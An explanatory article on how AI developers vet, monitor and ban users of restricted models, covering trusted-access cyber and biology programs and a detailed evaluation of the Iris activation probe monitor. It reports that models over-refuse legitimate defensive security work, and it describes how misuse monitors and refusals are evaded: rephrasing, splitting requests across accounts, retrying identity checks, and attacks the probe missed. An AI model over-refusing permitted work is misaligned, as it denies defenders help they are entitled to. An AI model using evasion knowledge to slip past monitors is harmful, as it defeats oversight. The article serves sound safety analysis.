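# How AI developers screen, monitor and remove users in early access programs

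## What it means to make a release safer by controlling its users

AI companies often release a new system first to a limited group of people they choose, and monitor how those people use it. In April 2022, OpenAI offered a preview of DALL·E 2, a system that turns a written description into a realistic image, to what it called trusted users. Most of them were OpenAI employees or "company friends", according to Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public*, and the company kept the group small so that people could check the images for signs of misuse. Everyone in the preview had to follow a content policy. Software flagged images that might break it, human reviewers checked the flags, and users with confirmed violations lost their accounts, as Jang explained in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). OpenAI then admitted people from a waitlist in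 weekly batches, and by September it had dropped the waitlist. In its announcement, *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), OpenAI said that lessons from real-world use had made the wider release possible.

The preview was an early access program, in which a developer makes an AI system available to a limited group of users before, or instead of, general release. The content policy was a usage policy, the developer's published rules on what users may do with the system. Screening means deciding who may join, based on identity, organisation, stated purpose or measured behaviour. Monitoring means watching what admitted users do, with sensors, human reviewers or automated classifiers (programs that sort text or images into categories such as permitted and forbidden). Removal means suspending or ending a user's access when the developer suspects a breach of the rules, based on evidence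 that can be wrong.

The practice is a little older than DALL·E 2. In June 2020, OpenAI opened its GPT-3 language models to outside customers in a private beta. OpenAI (2020) approved customers and uses case by case, asked each applicant who the end users would be and how the applicant would deal with misuse, and promised to cut off anyone using the models for harassment or spam. It said it had not published the models because nobody can adjust access to a published model that turns out to have harmful applications.

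*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the general approach its name. Users work with the AI system through an interface the developer runs, and never hold a copy of it. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. A person with a copy can remove the safety features or pass the copy on, and the developer can't see this happen or take the copy back. So most of what follows applies to systems that run on the developer's own computers, or at least stay connected to them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests extending the idea by letting credentialed researchers download some powerful models, following the example of biomedical archives such as the UK Biobank, but the safety of such a scheme would depend almost entirely on the screening.

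### Controlling the user and controlling the model

Shevlane gives the example of a developer that does not want its language model to give medical diagnoses. The developer can remove medical text from the training data, which Shevlane calls a software-level control, or use a procedural control, vetting users and turning away those who want the model for diagnosis. Model-level safeguards also include training the model to refuse certain requests and blocking its outputs with a filter. User-level safeguards are screening, monitoring and removal.

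A filter that blocks prohibited outputs can also give a developer grounds to act against the user. Michigan Public (2022) reported that DALL·E 2 produced nothing when a description broke the content rules, and displayed a warning that repeated attempts could get the user's account suspended.

Developers nearly always combine measures on access with measures on the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an analysis of twelve companies' published policies, found the two together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says its members layer several protections because each has known weaknesses. For instance, a model trained to refuse a forbidden request can still comply when a user rephrases the request or breaks it into steps.

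Even with better refusal training, developers would still have a reason to control who uses a model. The same request can be defensive or harmful depending on who sends it, and a filter that checks only the text must answer both senders or refuse both. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to fix the flaws or from someone planning to exploit them. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses a question from biology: which features of viral surface proteins do human antibodies recognise? A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but so might someone trying to modify a virus to escape the immune system, who can split that plainly harmful project into ordinary-looking questions.

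Asking users to explain themselves in the chat does not help much, since anyone can type "I am a security researcher". It may even backfire. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat people doing defensive security work, found that models refused more often when users said they were authorised. The paper suggests that such statements mark the request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate them with attackers, who often use them. Wybitul proposes getting the context from sources the user cannot easily fake: an identity document, an employer, or a government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens.

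Developers now do a version of this through trusted access schemes, which give vetted users a more capable or less restricted version of a model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same request at different levels of access. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write a working attack on a publicly known software flaw, while the version for vetted defenders wrote it. The vetted version declined a further request to run the attack against a live target. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a smaller group under stronger checks, complied.

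Anthropic offers the same underlying model as two products, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general release with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic had earlier held that no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of this class, and let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later, it released a public version with new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

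In the DALL·E 2 preview, OpenAI controlled users in addition to controlling the model. In trusted access, controls on users partly replace controls on the model. The developer relaxes the model's refusals for people it trusts, though OpenAI still blocks some uses, such as stealing credentials, even for vetted defenders. An impostor who passes the screening therefore faces weaker model-level safeguards than a member of the public would. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) still favours tiered access as a better way to balance helping defenders and hindering attackers, but acknowledges that it would not eliminate the risk.

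### The safety argument in four claims

In other industries a company that wants to show its product is safe enough may write a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, takes its definition from a British defence standard: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how to build one for an AI assistant by breaking the broad claim into smaller ones that somebody can test. The argument that an early access program is safe because the developer controls its users comes apart into four:

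1. Screening keeps out most of the people who would misuse the system.
2. Monitoring catches the ones who get in anyway.
3. Removal stops the ones it catches.
4. What the developer learns from the small group carries over to a wider release.

A developer could test its screening by paying people to apply under false pretences and counting how many it admits. Wybitul thinks developers can make the requirements strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries, but this proposal is untested. Wybitul expects ordinary identity checks to serve mainly as a deterrent and as a trail for investigators.

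Developers can use a red team, a group paid to attack the safeguards, to measure how much gets past the monitors. Some classifiers miss a harmful project when the user spreads it over many innocent-looking requests or several accounts, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges.

Whether removing a user works depends on how hard it is for them to come back under another name, and Clymer and colleagues propose a way to measure this. While the red team attacks the model, the developer does not ban anyone, since constant bans would ruin the experiment. Instead, it tells the attackers when they would have lost their accounts and adds a penalty to the time they have spent. The developer bases the size of the penalty on the work of a separate team, whose only task is to find ways around the identity checks. On this view, a ban works if the delay is long enough to make a person give up. Their developer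 is hypothetical, and it is concerned with novices who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The same delay might be trivial for a well-funded criminal group or a government.

Developers rely on the fourth claim when they widen access. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes learning as much as possible at small scale and applying the lessons before larger launches. This approach has some merit. OpenAI had prepared for people using GPT-3 to spread political disinformation, but it found a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, which would have been hard to predict without real users. Before inviting a million people to use DALL·E in July 2022, the company also began rejecting uploaded images with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. *DALL·E now available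 in beta* (2022) lists both among the steps the company took after learning from the preview.

But some findings from a preview apply to a wider release better than others. If one user in a small preview finds a trick for getting past the filter, that trick will still exist when a million people have access. A low rate of misuse is less likely to carry over, because the developer chose the preview's users. Clymer and colleagues add that safeguards can become less effective after release as the pool of adversaries grows, so the hypothetical developer they describe tests them continually.

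This puts the first claim in tension with the fourth. Better screening makes the admitted group less like the public, so the group's good behaviour is weaker evidence about how a general release would go.

### Three kinds of program, three kinds of misconduct

The most familiar releases limited to chosen users are of AI models, such as the GPT-3 beta, the DALL·E 2 preview and Claude Mythos 5.2. Developers do not always choose the users alone. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the Trump administration had approved, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators routinely run the tiers of access.

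Developers worry most that these models will be used for a serious cyberattack or for help with a biological or chemical weapon. *Addressing Misuse*, a web summary of the Google DeepMind paper, defines misuse as a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. Usage policies prohibit much more than that. The DALL·E 2 policy ruled out political and adult images, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, and a user could break it without hurting anybody. Monitoring teams count any breach of the policy as misuse, so their totals don't measure how much harm users caused.

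In a driving beta, a carmaker gives unfinished driving software to selected owners, who use it on public roads. Tesla's is the best-known. The harm to prevent is a crash, which may injure people who never agreed to take part. The owner has to supervise the software by watching the road and taking over when it makes a mistake. Misconduct is mostly failing to supervise, such as by looking at a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Hardly anyone who does this wants a crash, so a definition of misuse that requires intent to harm would miss nearly all of it. Shevlane's account of structured access does cover it, because the aim there is to prevent harm whether or not the user intends it. The carmaker also has to monitor the driver's behavior, rather than typed input as a chatbot's developer does.

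Programs of the third kind give outside researchers access to a model to study it, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public gets. OpenAI ran an academic program of this kind alongside its 2020 beta. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), the risks to the developer include leaks of trade secrets, evaluators who work for several companies and unintentionally carry know-how between them, and, in extreme cases, evaluators who misuse their extra access. Misuse is especially hard to define here because a researcher testing whether a model will help with an attack has to ask it for that help, and to someone monitoring the program the request looks the same as a real attempt.

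### How to count misuse

Judging these programs requires a few statistical terms, and a clothes shop with an alarm gate at its door can illustrate them. If 1,000 people visit the shop in a day and 10 of them steal something, the base rate of theft is 1%. For an AI system, the base rate is the share of users who misuse it, or the share of uses that are misuse.

The gate rings for 8 of the 10 thieves, so its recall, the share of all real misuse that gets flagged, is 80%. It also rings for 40 honest customers because the cashier forgot to take the tags off their purchases. These are false positives, legitimate users wrongly flagged. The guard stops 48 people and finds stolen goods on 8, so the gate's precision, the share of flagged cases that really are misuse, is one in six. Turning up the sensitivity would probably catch another thief and stop more honest customers. The Frontier Model Forum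 describes the same trade-off in monitoring AI.

Precision depends on who is in the shop as well as on the gate. If the owner starts admitting only people with a membership card, and thefts drop to 1 in 1,000 visitors, the same gate still rings for about 40 honest people for every 1,000 visitors but catches at most one thief. Almost every alarm is then false. Good screening lowers the precision of monitoring in an early access program in the same way.

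The guard can measure precision by checking the bags of everyone the gate stops. Recall is harder to measure, because the gate has no record of the two thieves who didn't set it off. The shop can at least count its stock at the end of the month. An AI developer usually has no equivalent count, so it can often say what share of its flags were right but has little idea how much it missed.

Now suppose the owner opens a second shop with an evening for card-holders only, sees no theft, and decides that the new shop doesn't need a gate. This is a selection effect, an error in an estimate that arises because the people observed differ from the people it is meant to describe. The count of thefts was correct for the card-holders, but it may not hold when the shop opens to everyone the following Saturday.

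## How AI developers decide who gets in

A developer that screens applicants can try to establish four things: identity (who the person or organisation is), competence (whether they have the skills of the profession they claim), intent (what they mean to do with the model) and authority (whether they have permission to do it to the systems involved). A penetration tester, for instance, needs a company's consent to attack its network in search of weak points, and doing so without consent is usually a crime.

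An applicant's identity is the easiest thing to check, but it reveals little about what they will do. Intent matters most, but developers cannot check it directly, so they infer it from the applicant's stated purpose or employer. A hospital, for example, has obvious reasons to defend its own network. Tesla used a Safety Score to measure how applicants drove, but developers of AI models have relied mostly on forms and documents.

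### Reviewing the product

When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside customers in 2020, it looked mainly at what they planned to build. Customers in the private beta could experiment with the model but had to pass a review before taking an application live. According to Packt's *Going live*, OpenAI counted an application as live once more than five people received its outputs, even if they were all colleagues. A developer who went live without approval could lose access immediately and perhaps permanently.

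Besides asking about end users and misuse, the reviewers considered how open-ended the product was. OpenAI thought tools for generating large amounts of text from any prompt were especially easy to misuse. Applicants could improve their chances of approval by limiting the product to one topic, filtering its outputs, capping their length or having a person check them.

The review let OpenAI compare a customer's stated intent with the product's design. It did not establish whether the customer was competent, and a spammer could describe a harmless product. Reviewers also had to guess which designs were dangerous, and at least one guess was poor. OpenAI had capped output length because it expected propagandists to generate long articles, but a pilot study found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI came to suspect that short messages amplifying misleading content were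 the greater risk.

In November 2021, OpenAI (2021) dropped the waitlist. Developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting the same day, but OpenAI kept its review before launch. The company later explained that it had relaxed the screening because it had become more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. Where it could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, as with adult content, it banned the whole category.

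Reviewing products works best when each product does one fixed thing. It works poorly for general assistants and coding agents, whose users can ask for something different with each request. Developers have turned to checking the users of those products.

### Checking the person

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Individuals who passed an automated identity check got fewer refusals when they did security work. Security teams that needed a still more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only program.

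In April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added tiers for users willing to do more to prove that they were defenders. Those in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled programs without their source code.

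OpenAI wanted to base these decisions on "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, and to automate them over time. Automation lets developers admit thousands of people and reduces the scope for favouritism. But a criminal with a genuine passport can pass an identity check, so the higher tiers need other evidence.

The answer a user gets depends on their tier. In OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparison, the versions that refused a request offered safer help instead. The ordinary model offered a tool that checks whether a system runs the vulnerable software, and the version for verified defenders offered to help check systems the user's organisation owned.

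The user who asked for the live attack named a target but gave no evidence of permission to attack it. OpenAI may have settled the question of permission in advance, since it agrees approved uses with customers who get GPT-5.5-Cyber. Even so, GPT-5.5-Cyber and the version for verified defenders received the same request, and the user's tier determined the answer. OpenAI acknowledged that to expand access, it would need to be more confident about which systems people target and whether they have authorisation.

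Screening also has to cover account security, because anyone who steals an approved user's password gets that user's access. From June 1, 2026, OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive cyber models to turn on Advanced Account Security. Organisations could instead attest that their staff log in by a method that resists phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving away their passwords.

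By August, OpenAI was offering its cyber models through a two-tier program called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue includes GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual cyber filters, and Daybreak Red includes GPT-5.6-Cyber for more advanced work, such as confirming that an attacker could exploit a flaw. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been struggling with high refusal rates across the leading models.

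OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, on November 5, first to a small number of approved customers, as Shao reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026). An organisation needs a separate approval on top of Daybreak Red access, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, an entry in a software directory. Admitting the wrong person is also riskier than before. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, without making it much more capable. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the new model as a major leap in security research, so an impostor would get a more capable model as well as a more permissive one.

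### Choosing organisations

Anthropic started with far fewer users. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally, to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that members would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

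In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

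The criterion measures how much harm an attack on the organisation would do, which is only indirect evidence of how the organisation will behave. A company with that much to protect has a strong motive to use the model for defence, and it has authority over its own code. But choosing a reliable company does not guarantee that only authorised people will use its access, and some people did use Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation.

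Selecting users by importance also leaves the developer a lot of discretion. Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that the company was still working on a formal application scheme for its Mythos models.

Anthropic introduced that scheme on October 6. It already had a Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted professionals fewer refusals on its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. It divided the program into three tiers and added Claude Mythos to all of them (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Glasswing members are moving to the highest tier. The requirements below come from Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

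| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence, beyond identity or business registration | Work it permits | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | A description of their security work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Proof of skill in attack testing | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
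| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorisation to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks | Attack testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | 25 | None |

The proof Anthropic requires for Red Team Access depends on who is applying, though a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. An established testing firm needs one credential that Anthropic can check independently, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a catalogued software flaw. A smaller firm without such a credential must have a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or sample of its work.

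These requirements establish competence, and an impostor can't meet them with a passport alone. Anthropic checks authority less strictly. In-house teams must confirm that someone responsible for the systems authorises each test in advance, but the guide does not require them to submit the authorisations. Applicants for Specialized Access, however, must show their authority, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

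Anthropic requires individuals to present an original government-issued photo ID, does not accept employee badges, and may also require a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, stores the images. An applicant who fails can try again after seven days. This helps a researcher who left out a certificate, but it also gives an impostor repeated chances to find out what works.

### Relying on institutions in biology

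OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life sciences research, in April 2026. Only qualified US companies could apply for access, and the first users included Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. In June, OpenAI extended eligibility to organisations worldwide, as Tarre reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

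By late November there were two tiers. Discovery is for everyday scientific work, such as analysing data and planning experiments, and has stricter monitoring. Research is for frontier biology, and a limited set of its members can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Approval for Discovery does not carry over to Research.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes how an organisation gets access to the model. Someone with authority to represent the organisation verifies it and explains its research and how it intends to use the model. If OpenAI approves, a verified owner or administrator accepts the terms and authorises activation. Administrators then turn the model on for approved users. US university labs apply through their lead researcher, and one lab's approval does not cover the rest of the university.

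OpenAI has a separate form for organisations that want to use its mainstream models for biology. The form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, asks for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. A cancer institute that wants help with tumour genetics would easily meet this requirement, unlike a marketing agency asking about viruses. The terms also call for channels for reporting misconduct, controls against malicious insiders and a named person to oversee access. The institution must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse.

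OpenAI therefore checks the institution's identity and uses its mission as evidence of intent, but leaves much of the vetting of individual scientists to the institution. This makes sense where the institution already supervises its laboratories closely. It protects less well against a trusted scientist who secretly plans to cause harm, because their requests would look much like the institution's normal work. The form checks for authority to sign for the organisation, which differs from the authority a penetration tester needs and does not show that a particular experiment is permitted.

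Anthropic announced a similar scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, in September 2026 alongside its cybersecurity program, according to Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

### Approval by a government

In June 2026 the Trump administration took over part of the screening when it approved the first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also issued an export control directive suspending all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Access resumed on July 1.

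Government officials may know things about an applicant that a company cannot find out, such as links to a foreign intelligence service. But a developer cannot tell from a list of approved names whether officials checked an applicant's identity, security, usefulness to the country or political connections. A rejected applicant cannot correct a mistake without knowing why it was rejected.

By August, GPT-5.6 Sol was available with reduced safeguards through Daybreak Blue, so OpenAI was again screening users itself. The government has kept a role in the top tier of Anthropic's program, through the joint reviews for Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also describes the company's work with the government to choose more members for Project Glasswing.

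### The case for admitting defenders first

The cybersecurity schemes are based on an idea called differential access, which holds that a developer should arrange access so that defenders gain more from a model than attackers do. If a developer refuses everyone access to a model that finds software flaws, honest defenders go without, while some attackers can still get similar tools by downloading a slightly weaker model, stealing a leading one or, if they are governments, building their own. Supporters of differential access call this danger an "offensive overhang".

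How strictly a developer should screen users depends on how dangerous the model's abilities are. If they are modest, the developer should release the model widely and encourage defenders to use it. As they grow more dangerous, the developer should vet users and divide them into tiers. A model that could give a small criminal group the abilities of a government's hackers should go to very few defenders, perhaps through a service that the developer supervises.

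By this argument, developers should favour the organisations among those defenders that can keep the model secure and whose work protects other people. The maker of an operating system protects millions of users when it fixes a flaw, while a school that fixes its own website protects mainly itself. By the same reasoning, Anthropic was right to begin Project Glasswing with large software companies.

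Early access gives partners only a temporary head start. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. By that June, Anthropic's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

Finding flaws has become easier than verifying and repairing them, and a flaw remains dangerous until somebody fixes it. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Project Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. There is good evidence that early access helps defenders find flaws, but it is much less certain that they can fix enough of them before attackers catch up.

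The argument is weaker in biology. A software company can send out a patch within days, but a new vaccine takes far longer to develop, test and distribute, so a few months' head start helps less. The benefit of restricting a biology model therefore depends more on keeping dangerous people out for as long as possible.

### Objections and replies

Even in cybersecurity, verified people can misuse a model. An employee may turn against their employer, and a skilled penetration tester may also commit crimes. Requiring proof of competence makes this worse in one respect, because it selects people who could do serious damage.

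Developers reply that screening is only one layer of protection. Anthropic normally requires members of its verification program to let it retain their data so that it can investigate misuse, and it bans extortion and mass destruction of data in every tier. Identity checks should deter a professional with a career to lose, but they would do little to deter a foreign agent with a convincing job. The developers' argument also relies heavily on monitoring.

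Anthropic also gives some customers a model's results without letting them interact with it directly. Since August, business customers of its Claude Security product have been able to have Claude Mythos 5 scan their code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit, which removes much of the opportunity for misuse. A list of flaws in somebody else's code would still help an attacker, so the arrangement works only if customers scan code they have authority over.

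Another objection is that the screening requirements favour large firms. Eight of the 17 early members of Trusted Access for Cyber that OpenAI named in April were banks or investment firms, including Goldman Sachs and BlackRock. Big companies already have security certificates, managed devices and staff who can fill in the forms. A small water utility may have none of these, and attackers know that such utilities are often less protected.

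OpenAI and Anthropic offer several remedies. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) points to $10 million in credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws, including the security firms Socket and Trail of Bits. Anthropic has a $35 million fund for open-source security and offers free scans to open-source projects. Both companies are also putting their models into security vendors' products, which smaller organisations may already use. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes this as a way to reach many more organisations.

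These measures can spread the benefits without admitting everyone, and individuals can now apply for Anthropic's lowest tier. But Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need advanced cyber tools, while Project Glasswing had about 200 organisations after its June expansion. Anyone who relies on a vendor's product also gets only the functions the vendor chose to build.

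Screening users is also less useful when attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, it expected many capable cyber models to be available soon, including open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run without an identity check.

Supporters can reply that differential access is meant only to give defenders a head start, on the assumption that attackers will catch up. This is a fair defence of temporary screening, but also a reason not to keep the same screening indefinitely. Once an equally capable model is free to download, strict screening delays honest users and barely hinders attackers. Developers would then have reason to relax the checks on the older model and reserve the strictest ones for newer models with no downloadable equal.

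## How AI developers watch users and remove them

Screening happens before a user sends any requests, and an approved user may then send thousands. The developer has to check those requests to catch an impostor or an employee who turns against their employer. OpenAI therefore announced new automated monitoring alongside its Trusted Access for Cyber program, and vetted members must still follow OpenAI's usage policy.

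A test conversation in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell misuse from legitimate work. A user tells an AI agent that a company is retiring its billing system. The agent checks which machines it can reach and lists what is on them. The user then asks it to overwrite the payment ledger so that nobody can recover the data. Either an administrator closing down the system or a saboteur might make this request.

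### From a request to a human reviewer

Developers of commercial AI services normally log customers' prompts and the model's responses so that reviewers can investigate them. Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer does not store their prompts. This leaves the developer with much less evidence if it later suspects misuse.

Automated systems check users' requests first. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among the company's tools, along with hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. For some cybersecurity and biology requests, OpenAI holds the response during an extra check, then delivers or withholds it. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice about the check does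 not by itself mean that the company has found a violation.

Developers also combine evidence from a whole conversation or account, because a request that looks harmless on its own can look worse in context. The request to list the machines looks worse next to the request to destroy the ledger, and worse still if the same account asked about a different company's ledger last week. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, considers how often it detects harmful content from a customer and how severe that content is.

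If the evidence is strong enough, a person reviews it. OpenAI's reviewers read the flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's past behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. At Microsoft, authorised employees do this on secure workstations after a manager approves their access. Microsoft lets some customers opt out of human review, usually because their data is sensitive, so nobody at Microsoft reads their conversations to correct a classifier's mistakes.

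In the billing example, a reviewer might find that the user had spent a month moving the same ledger to a new system, which would make the request look routine. But the reviewer still could not phone the company to ask whether it was closing the old system.

### From a delay to a ban

Developers have several ways to respond before they remove anyone. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for software developers, describes a delayed response as a first, "lower-consequence" step when a user may be breaking the rules. If OpenAI is highly confident that the user has broken them, it may block that person from the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes another option, sending the request to a safer or less capable model. The company considers how severe the violation is and whether the user has done it before.

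In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would also be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence. After several such endings, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026).

A user's history can affect later requests. Users can report a mistaken block with a thumbs-down button, but OpenAI warns that this does not immediately remove any checks on the whole account. A security researcher whose ordinary work keeps triggering the classifier may therefore face delays for some time.

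The most severe penalty is a ban. OpenAI may disable the account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Anthropic bans users for repeatedly violating its usage policy, but also for breaking its terms of service or opening an account from a country it does not serve. The number of banned accounts is therefore a poor measure of misuse, and mistaken bans make it less accurate still.

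### When one user costs an organisation its access

Many people use a model without having an account with its developer. For example, a company might build a homework helper on an OpenAI model and send 50,000 students' requests through one business account. If one student tries to write malware, OpenAI sees only that the homework company sent a suspicious request.

The company can tell the students apart by attaching an optional safety identifier to each request. The identifier is a code that stays the same for each user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making it by hashing the username or email address, which scrambles it so that OpenAI can recognise a returning user without learning who they are.

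When OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity above its threshold, it may temporarily cut off only the user concerned if the customer has provided an identifier for each user. Without identifiers, OpenAI may cut off the entire organisation. If that organisation ran a homework helper for 50,000 students, all of them would lose access.

When OpenAI cannot tell which student was responsible, it has a reason to cut off the whole organisation, because blocking a single request would leave that student free to try again. Cutting off access stops the misuse and gives the organisation a strong incentive to police its users. But it also affects the other students, who have done nothing wrong and most of whom have never heard of a safety identifier.

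OpenAI usually warns an organisation before cutting off its access. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a customer whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error message and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the customer loses access. The homework company could use that week to find the student and close their account. A week is also a long time to leave a serious attacker with access, which may be why OpenAI can suspend access more quickly over suspicious cybersecurity activity.

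Anthropic also bases its warnings to such customers on the violations across their whole account. A service with a million users will produce more violations than one with a hundred, even if its users are better behaved, so a fair threshold has to account for the total number of requests.

Identifiers also depend on the customer's honesty and care. According to Microsoft, its tool for finding abusive end users relies on information that customers send with their requests. If a customer lets anyone sign up without checks, a blocked user may be able to return with a new identifier. The model's developer then relies on that customer for part of the screening, which the customer may do badly.

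### The Iris Cyber Probe

The rest of the process depends on how well the first classifier works. Alfano and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI published an unusually detailed test of such a classifier in November 2026.

The Iris Cyber Probe monitors Beam, the company's own language model. As Beam processes text, it produces activations, large sets of numbers that represent the text so far. The probe uses these numbers to calculate a harm score after every token (a word or part of a word) and raises a flag when the score crosses a threshold. The alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that reads what the user and the first model have written.

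The team trained the probe on 52,387 conversations. More than half came from real deployments, and in most of the others an AI system played the user. A language model split the conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled about 1.04 million chunks harmful or harmless. When the model's answers were inconsistent, the team left the chunk unlabelled and excluded it from training and testing, so the results leave out some of the most ambiguous cases.

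The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a set reserved for tuning. They then tested the probe on 6,282 other conversations. It detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks, while a text monitor based on the model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%.

The gap between the probe and Kimi K3 nearly disappears when they judge whole conversations. The probe flagged 94.1% of the conversations that contained something harmful, and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%. Both wrongly flagged between 5% and 6% of the harmless ones. A developer that only wants to choose which conversations to review would gain little accuracy from the probe. The probe is better at finding the harmful part of a conversation, which matters if the developer wants to stop the model before it finishes. In the billing conversation, the probe flagged both the request to destroy the ledger and the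 agent's attempt to do it, while Kimi K3 flagged neither.

Of the 2,828 harmful test conversations, 795 were first flagged only after the first harmful chunk had passed, and 168 were never flagged.

The probe needs little extra computation because Beam has already computed the activations. With 64 people using Beam at once, Beam's output fell by 4.8% when the probe shared a chip with the model and by only 0.6% when the probe had its own chip. The 0.6% figure does not include the cost of that extra chip, which raised the total from four to five.

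The team also replayed recorded attacks that had got past Beam's other safeguards. Of all attack attempts, 8.27% had succeeded without the probe, and only 0.56% would have succeeded unflagged with it. But the attacking system had never encountered the probe, so it could not adapt to it. A persistent human attacker who noticed which requests were blocked would probably do better.

### Why most flags are false

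Around 93% of the conversations the probe flagged were harmful, partly because about 45% of all the test conversations contained something harmful. The probe's precision would be far lower in ordinary use, where nearly everyone is honest.

To work out how much lower, a developer also needs the false positive rate, the share of legitimate uses that the monitor wrongly flags. (In the clothes shop from earlier, the gate rang for 40 of 990 honest customers, a rate of about 4%.) The formula is:

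precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The top line is the share of all uses that the monitor flags correctly. The bottom line adds the share that it flags wrongly.

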